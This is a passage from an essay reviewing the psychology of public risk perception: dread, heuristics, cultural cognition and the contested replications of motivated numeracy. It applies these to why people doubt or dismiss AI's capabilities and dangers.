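Someone who assumes linear growth adds another 11 hours and 20 minutes over the next two years, and expects AI to manage tasks of about 23 hours in early 2028. Someone who assumes exponential growth expects another 18-fold increase, to 216 hours, or more than five working weeks. The forecasts differ by a factor of nine after two years and by a factor of more than a hundred after four. The linear forecast might still turn out closer, since growth could slow, but a person with the bias does not choose it for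 that reason.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) lists exponential growth bias among the barriers that keep the public from engaging with warnings about extinction. The bias plausibly affects opinions of AI, but the size of the effect is unknown because most experiments on the bias concern savings, debt and epidemics. It also doesn't explain the forecasts of least progress. People who mistake exponential growth for linear growth still expect progress, whereas YouGov's respondents expected almost none on software in ten years.

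### Dread and the unknown

Car crashes kill far more people than nuclear power does, but nuclear power frightens people more. *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?* describes how Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and their colleagues tried to explain such differences in 1978. They asked people to rate 30 activities and technologies on nine characteristics, including whether people choose to take the risk, whether they can control it, how new it is, and whether it kills one person at a time or many at once. This method became known as the psychometric paradigm.

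The researchers then looked for ratings that rose and fell together, and Slovic grouped most of them under two headings. Dread covers hazards that feel uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal. The unknown factor covers hazards that are new, that scientists understand poorly and whose effects are delayed. *Effect of social media use on food safety risk perception* sets out the same grouping. Nuclear power scored high on both factors. Slovic found that the more people dreaded a hazard, the more they wanted it strictly regulated.

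Later work supports the dread factor better than the unknown factor. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024), in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, collected ratings of 1,004 hazards, including AI. The nine characteristics accounted for about 82% of the variation in how risky people thought the hazards were. Dread emerged clearly as a factor, but newness and unfamiliarity were associated with it at least as strongly as with a separate factor. In *Public health crisis as a stress test*, Americans' ratings of COVID-19, mpox and their vaccines also did not always separate into the two factors.

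AI is therefore easier to rate on each characteristic separately than to place on a map with two axes. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) assumes, without measuring it, that AI is a typical case of high novelty and low control. Surveys that asked about similar characteristics give a rougher but more factual picture. In the table, the scores out of 7 come from 1,850 people in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025), and the percentages come from Gottfried and colleagues.

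| Characteristic | Perceived risk rises when | Evidence on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Control | People feel unable to control the hazard | 4.8 out of 7 for the statement that we risk losing control over our lives as AI takes over decisions; 67% have little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI |
| Catastrophe | Many people could die at once | 4.9 out of 7 for the statement that unchecked AI development could pose an existential threat |
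| Newness | People have little experience of the hazard | About half have heard a lot about AI, up from 26% in 2022 |
| Choice | People do not choose to run the risk | About half never use chatbots, but 60% read AI search summaries |

Since 4 is the midpoint of the scale, people on average agreed only mildly with the two warnings. The table also suggests that AI is quickly becoming more familiar. On this theory, that should make it less frightening, but Gottfried and colleagues found that adults under 30, who stand out for their use of AI, are more likely than older people to expect it to harm society and themselves.

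People may have different things in mind when they rate "AI". When Pew asked respondents which technology first came to mind, about three in ten named chatbots and about one in ten mentioned robots or science fiction, such as *The Terminator*. People who picture a chatbot may find the danger hard to imagine, because chatbots are familiar and users can close the window. Those who picture a robot army will find the danger easy to imagine but may dismiss it as fiction.

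The paradigm predicts that people who feel a hazard is catastrophic and out of their control will want strict rules. This holds up for AI, which most Americans want regulated more. The paradigm is much less useful for explaining disbelief. Hussain and colleagues' 82% refers to differences between hazards, averaged over many people, so it doesn't explain why one person fears AI and a neighbour dismisses it. Someone who believes that AI can do very little will also rate its catastrophic potential as low, so doubt about its abilities may cause the low danger rating rather than result from it.

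### Liking, disliking and the affect heuristic

Individuals do use the affect heuristic. When they need to judge a technology quickly, they often consult their general feeling about it. If they like it, they rate its benefits high and its risks low, and if they dislike it they do the reverse. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) notes that research on subjects from gene technology to nuclear energy has repeatedly found that people who see a technology as more useful tend to see it as safer. In reality, risk and benefit often go together, because people rarely keep a technology that is both dangerous and useless.

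Something similar seems to hold for AI. Gabbiadini et al. (2024) found that the more social risk people saw in AI, the less social value they saw in it. This would explain why a person might call AI both worthless and a menace, which otherwise looks odd. Dislike could produce both judgements without any particular belief about how the systems work.

The heuristic is worse at explaining the results of the Future of Life Institute's quiz, where high scorers were more likely than low scorers to accept both the warning about extinction and the promise of cures. If feelings drove both answers, people who accepted one argument should have tended to doubt the other. About three in ten people in Gottfried and colleagues' survey also expected AI's effects on society to be equally positive and negative.

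A general feeling about AI probably shapes the opinions of people who have thought little about it more than those of people who have thought about it a lot. It may also lower estimates of AI's abilities indirectly, because someone who sees no benefit in a product has little reason to find out how good it is. But the link is loose, since a person can think that faked videos of politicians benefit nobody because the software works so well.

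### The examples that people remember

In 1973, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the availability heuristic, in which people judge how common or likely something is partly by how easily examples come to mind. AI blunders come to mind easily because they are short and funny and need no explanation. A long proof that no reader can follow is much harder to remember. This predicts that people will underrate AI's abilities and worry more about harms they have seen or heard about than about harms that have never happened.

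Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. According to a summary by DIZH, a digitalisation initiative of Zurich's universities, participants were more concerned about immediate risks such as job loss and discrimination than about AI threatening humanity. About seven in ten of Pew's respondents expect AI to make their personal information less secure, and most of them have probably heard of a data breach.

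*Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, however, found that people agreed more with the statement about an existential threat (4.9) than with the one about widespread job losses (4.2), although job losses are much easier to picture. The wording may explain this, because the first statement was about what "unchecked" development "could" do, while the second made a stronger claim about what AI "is likely to" do. Films could also make an AI takeover easy to imagine, even though nobody has lived through one. Availability can therefore explain either result after the fact, so it is a weak guide to what people will fear next.

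The theory of social amplification of risk, which Roger Kasperson, Slovic and others proposed in 1988, describes how examples reach people. News of a hazard passes through journalists, officials, campaigners and friends, and each of them can make the hazard seem larger or smaller. The reaction can then have effects far beyond the original harm. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania killed nobody at the time, but it led to stricter rules and did lasting damage to the American nuclear industry.

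For AI, the theory predicts that an incident with few victims could shift public opinion a great deal if enough people passed it on, and that a serious hazard could stay obscure. Kelly and colleagues' method shows why people might spread news of AI's failures more readily than news of its abilities. To find questions as striking as the blunders that had spread online, they looked for ones that were simple, relatable and shocking to see a model fail. An error can have all three qualities and still be rare. To learn that a model can exploit a critical security flaw, people have to read a technical report, and fewer of them will share that with their friends.

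Amplifying one risk does not necessarily make people worry less about another. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, participants who read dramatic warnings about AI remained just as worried about its present harms. The theory's weakness is that it gives no reliable way to tell in advance which events people will amplify. Nobody could have used it to predict whether an AI incident would provoke a lasting reaction, as Three Mile Island did, or be joked about for a week.

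### Why dread does not produce urgency

Hardly any voters name AI as their top issue, despite public fear of it. One reason may be that a danger people dread can still seem remote. *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of nuclear war, which people dread intensely but consider fairly unlikely. If people see AI catastrophe the same way, they could sincerely fear it and still give it little attention.

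That cannot be the full answer, because half of the Future of Life Institute's respondents thought significant harm was very likely without proper safeguards. Some of them may have expected the safeguards to arrive. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest two other obstacles: people avoid thinking about death, and they find nothing in stories of extinction that relates to their own lives. Both seem plausible, and both would keep people from dwelling on a danger they accept in principle.

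The polls also measure different things. Respondents asked about dread can say they fear any number of hazards, but those asked for the single most important issue have to choose between AI and problems such as inflation, healthcare and war. A voter who expects AI to do great harm one day can still want Congress to deal with grocery prices first.

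## Cultural cognition: how group values shape beliefs about risk

Mental shortcuts help explain why most people fear nuclear power more than driving, but they are much less useful for explaining why two people who read the same newspapers disagree about nuclear power. The theory of cultural cognition attributes many of these disagreements to people's tendency to form beliefs about risk that fit their group's values. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, developed the theory with colleagues including Paul Slovic, the psychologist behind the ratings of dread and the unknown. They worked mainly on climate change, nuclear power and guns. Other researchers have since confirmed part of the theory, but most attempts to reproduce its most famous result have failed.

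### From anthropology to opinion surveys

The theory descends from *Risk and Culture* (1982), a book by the British anthropologist Mary Douglas and the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky. They thought disputes about danger were partly disputes about what kind of society to live in. Once a community agrees that an activity is dangerous, it can blame and restrict the people who do it. People who see industry as a source of inequality find it easy to believe that factories harm health, because that belief justifies controls on factories. People who admire business success resist the belief for the same reason.

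Kahan's *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk* describes the two dimensions Douglas used to classify ways of life. "Group" measures how much people depend on one another instead of fending for themselves. "Grid" measures how much rank, sex, family or office determines what a person may do.

Testing the theory required measuring where a person stood on these dimensions. Karl Dake, Wildavsky's doctoral student, made the first attempt in the early 1990s with surveys of people in San Francisco and Oakland. He built separate scales for hierarchy, egalitarianism and individualism, and later added one for fatalism. Other researchers found that people's answers to the items within a scale were often inconsistent, and that a person could score high on both hierarchy and egalitarianism. The theory predicts that hierarchists will dismiss warnings about pollution and egalitarians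 will accept them, so it makes no prediction for someone who scores high on both.

Douglas and Wildavsky also left a gap in their explanation. They said people hold certain beliefs because those beliefs help sustain their way of life, but a belief can be useful to a group without any individual having a reason to adopt it. Kahan and his colleagues tried to fill the gap with ordinary psychology, explaining the group pattern as the result of individuals pursuing their own ends.

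### The two value scales

Kahan's group replaced Dake's scales with two of their own. Each runs between opposites, so nobody can score high at both ends. The full questionnaire has 13 statements that place a person between hierarchy and egalitarianism, and 17 that place them between individualism and communitarianism. The table gives a few of the statements.

| Statement | Agreement moves the score towards |
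|---|---|
| "We have gone too far in pushing equal rights in this country." | Hierarchy |
| "Society as a whole has become too soft and feminine." | Hierarchy |
| "Discrimination against minorities is still a very serious problem in our society." | Egalitarianism |
| "The government interferes far too much in our everyday lives." | Individualism |
| "It's a mistake to ask society to help every person in need." | Individualism |
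| "It's society's responsibility to make sure everyone's basic needs are met." | Communitarianism |

People rate each statement on a four-point or six-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. The researchers reverse the answers to the egalitarian and communitarian statements and combine each set into one score. If someone gives 5 out of 6 to both the statement about government interference and the one about basic needs, the second answer becomes 2 after reversal, and the two average 3.5, the midpoint. A shorter version has six statements per scale, three in each direction.

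The two scores place each person on a map with four corners. Kahan's example of a hierarchical individualist is the cowboy of the Marlboro advertisements, who resents outside interference with his ranch but expects everyone on it to know their place. The theory predicts that he will dismiss the climate risk from his cows' methane and take social deviance seriously. Egalitarian communitarians, in the opposite corner, want more equality and collective provision, and the theory predicts that they will worry about industrial hazards.

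In American samples, people's answers within each scale were consistent with one another. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of this consistency that normally runs from 0 to 1, was above 0.70 for both full scales. The scales may not work elsewhere. Douglas thought they had an American feel, particularly in their picture of hierarchy, and Kahan suspects that a direct translation into Swedish or Portuguese would perform poorly. He replies that researchers in each country should write their own statements to measure the same underlying values. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because a failure abroad can always be blamed on the questionnaire.

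Many of the statements in the scales also resemble ordinary political opinions. Someone who tells a pollster that government regulation is a waste of time will probably also resist a claim that seems to call for regulation, and calling the opinion a "worldview" does not explain the resistance. The scales are useful mainly because they predict disagreements about risk better than party labels do.

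### How a factual claim acquires a social cost

Kahan's explanation begins with a claim about risk coming to signal membership of a group, which most claims never do. Americans do not split along political lines over whether antibiotics cure bacterial infections or whether mobile phones cause cancer, although both questions are technical and few people can check the answers. The claim that humans are causing climate change did become such a signal, and an American's opinion of it is now a fair guide to how that person votes.

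When people treat a belief as a sign of group membership, a person can lose friends, trust or work by accepting or rejecting it. In *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012) imagine a refinery worker in Oklahoma City who tells his coworkers that he is anxious about the climate, and an English professor in Boston who tells hers that the scientific consensus is a hoax. Their coworkers might start to avoid them.

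People therefore have a reason to judge new evidence by whether it supports their group's position. They read studies that support it generously and look for flaws in those that don't. They also decide who counts as an expert, often by what that person concludes. Kahan calls this identity-protective cognition, which means crediting or rejecting evidence to keep one's standing in a group. It need not be deliberate, and the refinery worker may sincerely find the sceptics more convincing. Cultural cognition is the form it takes in disputes about risk.

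Kahan doubts that many ordinary people define themselves by political ideology, since few spend much time thinking about politics. He thinks people are loyal mostly to their relatives, neighbours and coworkers, and that their political views roughly indicate who those people are. This helps to explain why the effect could be strong among people who hardly follow politics.

### Why it can be rational to be wrong

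An ordinary person's opinion of climate change has almost no effect on the climate but may have a large effect on their friendships. Suppose, for illustration, that a good climate policy would be worth $10,000 to each American, and that one person's opinion has a one in ten million chance of deciding whether the policy passes. Being right is then worth a tenth of a cent to that person. Keeping their coworkers' good opinion is worth far more, so they have a stronger incentive to agree with their coworkers than to be right.

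If everyone reasons this way, the country may reject the policy, and everyone would lose $10,000. No individual can avoid the loss by changing their own mind. Kahan and colleagues compare this to the tragedy of the commons, in which each herder gains by grazing one more animal, but together they ruin the pasture.

The argument assumes that people care only about their own gains. In the same example, one person's accuracy is worth $300,000 to the country, because the policy they have a tiny chance of deciding affects 300 million people. Someone who gave strangers' interests a thousandth of the weight of their own would value being right at about $300. Many people seem to vote with the country in mind, so the incentive to go along with the group is probably weaker than Kahan suggests. But the group's reaction is immediate and certain, while the benefit to the country is remote. Most people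 would also never think to calculate the $300,000.

### Who counts as an expert

In 2011 Kahan, Hank Jenkins-Smith and Donald Braman published *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus*, which tested whether people's values affect whom they regard as an expert. They surveyed about 1,500 American adults on climate change, nuclear waste disposal and laws allowing people to carry concealed handguns. On each subject, people with opposing values disagreed about both the danger and what most scientists thought.

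In an experiment, the researchers then asked participants to imagine that a friend was thinking of reading a book and wanted to know whether its author was a trustworthy and knowledgeable expert. The fictitious author had a doctorate from one elite university, a post at another and membership of the National Academy of Sciences. Everyone saw similar credentials, but the researchers randomly varied whether an extract from the book described the risk as high or low.

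When the author wrote that humans were causing dangerous global warming, 88% of egalitarian communitarians accepted the author as an expert, but only 23% of hierarchical individualists did. Hierarchical individualists were much more likely to do so when the author played down the danger. People who judge every scientist this way will come to believe that most real experts share their view, so public campaigns that announce a scientific consensus will have little effect on them.

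### Science literacy and climate change

Kahan and colleagues' 2012 study tested a popular alternative, that the public underestimates climate change because it does not understand science. They asked 1,540 American adults to rate the risk of climate change from 0 to 10. They also measured scientific knowledge, with questions such as whether antibiotics kill viruses, and numeracy, which is the ability to understand and use numbers. One of the numeracy questions concerned a bat and a ball that together cost $1.10, where the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. (The ball costs five cents.)

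Concern fell very slightly as scores on these tests rose, with correlations of −0.05 for scientific knowledge and −0.09 for numeracy. It should have risen if ignorance were the problem. Values made a much larger difference. Egalitarian communitarians rated the risk at 7.4 on average and hierarchical individualists at 3.15. The typical hierarchical individualist was a Republican-leaning independent and only slightly conservative, so the gap was larger than the two groups' party politics would predict.

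The study attracted attention because the gap between the groups widened as knowledge and numeracy rose. People with higher scores were a little more worried if they were egalitarian communitarians (correlation 0.08) and a little less worried if they were hierarchical individualists (−0.12). The gap also widened for nuclear power. Kahan and colleagues concluded that better-informed people are better at finding evidence for their group's position and explaining away evidence against it.

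These correlations are tiny. Squaring them shows that test scores account for about 0.6% and 1.4% of the variation in answers within the two groups. If answers within each group had a standard deviation of about 3 points (it was 3.4 in the whole sample), the gap between the groups was about 3.7 points among people who scored one standard deviation below average on the tests and 4.9 points among people who scored one above. Most of the disagreement was therefore present even among low scorers. The study was a survey, so it cannot show that learning science drives people apart. People who know more science may follow the political argument more closely and know better what their side thinks.

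In the 2012 data, hierarchy and individualism had coefficients of −0.46 and −0.30. If these are in standard units, as the size of the gap suggests, the two scales account for roughly a third of the differences in concern about the climate. That is a lot for a survey of attitudes, though the other two-thirds have other causes. Because climate change is one of the most divisive subjects in American politics, the scales should explain much less about hazards that have never become a political cause. Lennart Sjöberg, a Swedish psychologist and persistent critic of the theory, found that Dake's older scales accounted for only a small share of differences in perceived risk.

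### The skin-cream table

The most famous experiment in this research asks people to interpret a small table of invented results. In the politically neutral version, the results come from a test of a new cream for skin rashes. *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* (Yu and Opfer, 2024) gives the numbers, and the last column here adds the calculation that participants had to do themselves.

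| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Share who got better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 223 ÷ 298 = 74.8% |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 | 107 ÷ 128 = 83.6% |

Participants had to decide whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better or to get worse than people who did not. The answer depends on the recovery rates. Of the people who used the cream, 74.8% got better, compared with 83.6% of those who did not, so the users did worse by about 9 points. Two quicker comparisons wrongly suggest that the cream works. The first is that 223 users got better and only 75 got worse, which leaves out what happens to rashes without the cream. The second is that 223 users got better, compared with 107 non-users, which does not account for there being more than twice as many users.

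The difference barely reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance, so a doctor would want a bigger trial before abandoning the cream. But the question was only which conclusion the numbers supported, and the answer to that is clear.

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, gave 1,111 American adults either the skin-cream problem or the same numbers with a political subject. The political version compared cities that had banned carrying concealed handguns with cities that had not, and counted how many had seen crime fall or rise. The researchers swapped the column headings so that the correct answer was either that the ban reduced crime or that it increased crime. They also measured each person's numeracy, party and ideology.

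Most participants (59%) got the answer wrong, worse than chance, because the researchers had chosen numbers for which both shortcuts fail. On the skin cream problem, numeracy helped a great deal, and about 75% of people in the top tenth for numeracy were right. On the gun problem, only 57% of the top tenth were right. Numerate Democrats did well when the correct answer was that a ban cut crime and poorly when it was that a ban raised crime. Numerate Republicans showed the opposite pattern.

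Kahan and colleagues compared partisans whose politics matched the correct answer with partisans whose politics did not. The first group was 25 percentage points more likely to answer correctly among people with low numeracy, and 45 points more likely among people with high numeracy. The researchers argue that everyone starts with the shortcut and stops there if they like the answer. If they don't, they look again, but only the numerate can find out that the shortcut was wrong. On this account, numeracy improves accuracy only when the correct answer suits a person's politics, an effect the researchers call motivated numeracy.

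This very influential finding seemed to show that education could make political disagreement about facts worse. It depended on a 20-point difference between the two gaps, with a margin of error of 16 points, so the true difference could have been as small as 4 points.

### Attempts to repeat the result

The first failed replication soon appeared in *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, where Ballarini and Sloman (2017) found that people favoured politically agreeable answers but that numerate people did so no more than others. In a reply on its website, Kahan's research group, the Cultural Cognition Project (2017), objected that they had tested 66 students, hardly any of them conservative, and had changed the design. *Failure of failure to replicate* (2018) reprints an email in which Kahan tells the two researchers that their claim is misleading because their sample was smaller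 than his and varied less in politics and numeracy. He had a good point, since a sample with almost no conservatives cannot show how conservatives differ from liberals.

That defence does not work against the largest test. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, showed the original numbers to 2,355 Americans from a high-quality representative panel, after one of the original researchers had agreed that the panel was representative enough. Each person saw a table on one of five subjects: guns, healthcare, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxes. More numerate people did better by almost exactly the same amount whether or not the answer suited their politics. On guns, the subject of the original study, the political bias was 19 points among the less numerate half and 2 points among the more numerate half.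 The difference between the halves was not statistically significant, but it was in the opposite direction from the 2017 result.

Stagnaro and colleagues found that, overall, participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the right answer suited their political identity. Identity therefore seems to affect how people read a table, but being good with numbers doesn't seem to make the effect stronger.

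Their review of earlier work found similar results. One independent team had reproduced the numeracy effect, in Australia, while six studies had failed to find it and three had mixed results. Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025) also conclude in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases* that numeracy helps people solve the problems but may have no effect on the bias. In *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy*, participants judged two fictitious studies. More numerate people were better at telling the results apart, but the evidence was too weak to show whether numeracy affected their tendency to favour the result that suited their views.

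Yu and Opfer's own experiment gave mixed results. They recruited 1,000 American adults, 53% of them Democrats, through an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Motivated numeracy did not appear when the researchers sorted people by political identity, but it did when they sorted the same people by their prior beliefs about gun control. That would fit an explanation that Stagnaro and colleagues also consider, in which numerate people rely more on what they already believe and group loyalty has little to do with it. But when Stagnaro and colleagues tested this explanation directly in their larger and more representative sample, they found no sign of it.

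How the numbers are presented may matter more than either. Yu and Opfer drew the same data as shaded lines of equal length, so that participants could see the proportions, and accuracy was 75% higher than with the table. Gustafsson and colleagues gave 974 people in Britain a table about whether allowing Muslim prayer rooms increased support for extremism in German towns. Support had grown in 181 of the 242 towns with more generous rules (75%) and in 87 of the 104 towns with unchanged rules (84%). People again favoured the answer that suited their ideology, and a written explanation of the calculation barely reduced the bias. In a second experiment, printing the percentages in the table reduced it substantially.

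This suggests that much of the bias comes from saving effort. Working out two percentages for a stranger's survey is tedious, and people who give up will guess in line with what they already think. If they were determined to protect their identity, they would have misread the percentages too. However, percentages in a table are hard to deny, and a committed partisan could accept them and still dismiss the whole study as badly done, which the experiment did not measure.

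### The same pattern without bias

Even if people with different values do judge evidence differently, they may do so because they trust different sources, not because they are protecting their identities. The political scientists James Druckman and Mary McGrath made this objection in a 2019 article on how people form opinions about climate change. Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand have argued in a series of papers that the usual experiments cannot separate political motives from prior beliefs, because people who share a party tend to share beliefs. *The Roles of Identity- and Belief-Driven Motivated Reasoning and Source Credibility* (Cruz and Carpenter, 2024) describes the same possibility, that apparently partisan reactions to a message may come from people who want to be accurate and disagree about whom to believe.

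Bayes' rule shows how this could happen. To update a belief, a person multiplies the odds that it is true by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the belief were true than if it were false. Suppose two neighbours, Anna and Ben, both think there is a 20% chance that a new pesticide harms people. A government toxicologist then says it does.

Anna thinks the toxicologist would be three times as likely to announce the danger if it were real as if it were not. Her starting odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying them by 3 gives 0.75, which is a probability of 0.75 ÷ 1.75, or 43%. Ben thinks the toxicologist's agency wants more power and would call the pesticide dangerous whether or not it was. His likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and he stays at 20%.

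Both neighbours followed the rule exactly, and they now disagree by 23 points about a fact they agreed on that morning. The gap grows with further announcements. If two more toxicologists say the same and Anna thinks they reached their conclusions independently, her odds become 0.25 × 27, or 6.75, which is a probability of 87%. Ben, who thinks they all want the same thing, stays at 20%. A pollster who compared their opinions, or watched Ben ignore three experts in a row, could easily conclude that he was defending his group.

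Kahan also uses Bayes' rule, and locates the bias in the likelihood ratio. On his account, a politically motivated person weighs evidence according to whether it fits their group's views. Ben's ratio of 1 might come from his coworkers' contempt for the agency, or equally from years of watching it raise false alarms. He would respond to the announcement the same way in either case, so we can't tell from his response where the ratio came from.

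Kahan distinguishes both cases from confirmation bias, in which people weigh evidence by whether it fits what they already believe. He also accepts part of the critics' argument, writing that it proves nothing about bias if people see evidence and do not change their minds. They may have weighed the evidence properly but started from a strong belief, or they may have heard it all before.

### Separating trust from loyalty

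The experiment on expert credentials was meant to address the problem of trust. Every participant read about an equally distinguished scientist, so they could hardly have disagreed about the scientist beforehand. Participants who rejected the scientist's expertise did so only after learning the scientist's conclusion.

But a reasonable person can learn something about an expert from the expert's conclusions. If a stranger with a physics degree says that the Earth is flat, it makes sense to trust the stranger's knowledge of physics less. Suppose two readers judge from an author's credentials that there is an 80% chance the author is reliable. Suppose also that reliable experts are right 90% of the time on such questions and unreliable ones 50% of the time. One reader is 90% sure that humans cause global warming, and the other is 90% sure that they do not. If the author says that humans do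 cause it, then by Bayes' rule the first reader's confidence in the author should rise to 87% and the second's should fall to 59%. Their different opinions about the climate are enough to produce this 28-point gap, without any group loyalty.

The actual gap in the experiment was 65 points, but that is a difference in the share of people who accepted the author as an expert, not in how confident they were, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. Prior beliefs could account for some of the gap, perhaps most. Even then, the second reader could still be in error, because group loyalty may have helped make that reader so sure about the climate.

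Kahan has another answer, based on new issues. People have no prior beliefs about a technology they have never heard of, so if they still divide by values when they learn about it, prior beliefs can't be the cause. In a 2009 experiment on nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms, he and his colleagues found that people with opposing values divided after reading the same balanced information. This is good evidence against confirmation bias as the explanation, but weaker evidence against trust, because people who had never heard of nanotechnology would still have opinions of the companies that sell it and the agencies that regulate it. The same will be true of most new technologies, including AI.

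The table problems are a better test because they hardly depend on trust: people can judge which conclusion the numbers support without believing the researchers. Differing opinions of the source are therefore unlikely to explain the 9.3-point bias in Stagnaro and colleagues' study. The researchers also asked people beforehand what they believed about the subject, and controlling for those beliefs reduced the effect of political identity only to 8.1 points. A single survey measures beliefs imperfectly, so some of the remaining effect may still reflect prior beliefs. But this is the best evidence that identity has an effect of its own, and its size is probably a better guide to the strength of identity-protective cognition than the 45 points in the 2017 study.

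A bias of that size could still matter in politics, because people meet evidence on a divisive subject many times and the effect might accumulate, though it might also shrink outside the laboratory. Philosophers have also questioned how the motive is supposed to work, in *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?*. Group loyalty may not explain the behaviour, since people check a surprising answer more carefully than an expected one even when no group is involved. For example, they add up a restaurant bill a second time when it seems too high.

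The two explanations make different predictions about what would change Ben's mind. If he distrusts the agency because of its record, he should change his mind when he hears the same warning from someone he trusts, or when he can check the evidence himself. If he is protecting his place among his coworkers, a warning from one of them may also help, because it makes the belief safer to hold. But evidence he can check should help much less, because its quality wasn't what kept him from believing the warning. Bias fell when Gustafsson and colleagues printed the percentages, which favours the first explanation, at least for people reading a table with no coworkers watching.

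## Whether group identity explains disbelief about AI

Cultural cognition can explain disbelief about AI only if people's values or loyalties affect what they think AI can do. Most researchers who have looked for such effects measured something else, usually whether people like AI, trust it or expect to benefit from it. Their results are weak evidence about disbelief, since a person may dislike AI because they think it is capable.

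### Values and liking for AI

O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2023), in *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, surveyed 3,524 American adults in May 2021, 18 months before ChatGPT appeared. They adapted Kahan's scales for individualism and egalitarianism, and added scales for general risk aversion and techno-scepticism (discomfort with new technology and cynicism about its developers). Respondents said whether AI would benefit them and society, and whether they supported its use, "careful management" and regulation by government.

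The researchers then compared a statistical model that allowed the four values to affect these opinions with one that did not. The table shows the share of the differences between respondents that each model accounts for.

| Opinion | With the four values | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| AI will benefit me | 27% | 13% |
| AI will benefit society | 26% | 11% |
| Support for using AI | 47% | 46% |
| Support for careful management | 24% | 9% |
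| Support for government regulation | 20% | 8% |

Adding values to the model at least doubled the share of variation explained for every opinion except support for use. Values added almost nothing there, probably because both models include perceived benefit, which predicts support for use very well.

This result is partly circular, because one statement on the techno-scepticism scale is that "technology has become dangerous and unmanageable", and anyone who agrees with that is unlikely to be keen on AI. The figures also combine all four values, so the contribution of Kahan's two could be much smaller. Egalitarians, who are usually wary of new technologies, supported AI, even AI weapons, more than other people did. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues suggest that the public may see automated decisions as a check on hierarchy. Alternatively, AI may have had little political meaning in 2021, so egalitarians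 had no group position to follow.

At that time conservatives were warier of AI than liberals. *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* reports five experiments by the marketing researchers Noah Castelo and Adrian Ward. In the first, 400 people rated how comfortable they would be relying on AI. People one standard deviation more conservative than average were 0.13 standard deviations less comfortable with AI that diagnoses diseases, and 0.19 less comfortable with self-driving cars. These effects are small, and conservatism alone accounted for between 1% and 4% of the differences in comfort.

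The gap seemed to come from perceived risk. In a later experiment with 502 people, conservatives thought self-driving cars riskier than liberals did, but the two groups agreed about the risk of music recommendations. Castelo and Ward tried to win conservatives over to medical AI with arguments that appealed to purity, tradition and loyalty, but these worked no better than arguments about fairness.

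Five years later the difference had apparently reversed. YouGov found in July 2026 that Republicans were more likely than Democrats to use AI and to expect it to benefit society. The questions differ, so the size of the change is uncertain. But Castelo and Ward attributed conservative wariness to a deep-seated sensitivity to threat, and such a trait should not reverse its effect in five years. Something about AI's place in politics probably changed. Neither survey included a question about what AI could do.

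### Misreading AI's test results

Two experiments in Germany tested how people interpret evidence of AI's performance, which is closer to belief about its capability. Hemesath and Tepe (2025), in *Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy*, adapted the skin-cream problem for 1,692 adults in one study and 2,464 in another. In the first study, participants saw invented survey results about applications for parking permits. When clerks handled the applications, 348 people were satisfied and 98 were not (78% satisfied). When AI handled them, 202 were satisfied and 41 were not (83%). AI had the higher satisfaction rate, although the clerks had more satisfied customers in total. Other participants saw the same numbers with the labels swapped, so that the clerks did better, and a control group compared "Municipality A" with "Municipality B".

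A standard questionnaire had already measured each person's feelings about AI. Compared with the control group, the share who answered correctly was about 20 percentage points higher among people whose feelings strongly favoured the correct answer, and more than 20 points lower among people whose feelings ran strongly against it. Feelings about AI made no difference in the control group, so the bias came from the labels.

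The second study produced a similar pattern for the safety of self-driving cars. For software that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend, unwelcome results lowered accuracy but welcome ones did not raise it. All these figures describe people at the far ends of the scale, so a typical person's bias is smaller. They are not directly comparable with the 9.3-point average that Stagnaro and colleagues found for American political identity.

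This is the best evidence that people resist information about what AI can do, but it does not show that group loyalty is the reason. The bias was about as strong on the political left as on the right, although the test for such differences was not very sensitive. Support for stricter regulation had a clear effect only in the prison example, where it lowered accuracy by up to 15 points when the result was unwelcome. The measure of that support was poor. Answers to the questions about regulation were so inconsistent that the researchers relied on a single statement, and a different statement gave stronger effects.

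The German results also fit ordinary inference from prior beliefs. The questionnaire covered concerns that AI makes errors, so it partly measured what people already believed about AI's performance. Someone who expects AI to fail will accept a table that seems to confirm this and check one that does not. Hemesath and Tepe acknowledge that participants may have treated the table as a claim from a source they could distrust. They propose attributing the same numbers to either an independent scientific body or a partisan think tank, which would show how much of the bias comes from distrust of the source.

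### Threats to human identity

*Defending Human Identity* (Wang, 2026) links disbelief to a much larger group, the human species. Across ten studies, people who saw relations between humans and AI as zero-sum felt that AI threatened human identity. They refused to identify with AI and showed what Wang calls competence denial, which presumably means refusing to credit AI with ability. Both responses were stronger when AI outperformed people and when humans and AI shared the task. They were weaker for dangerous tasks, perhaps because people take little pride in work they would be glad to avoid.

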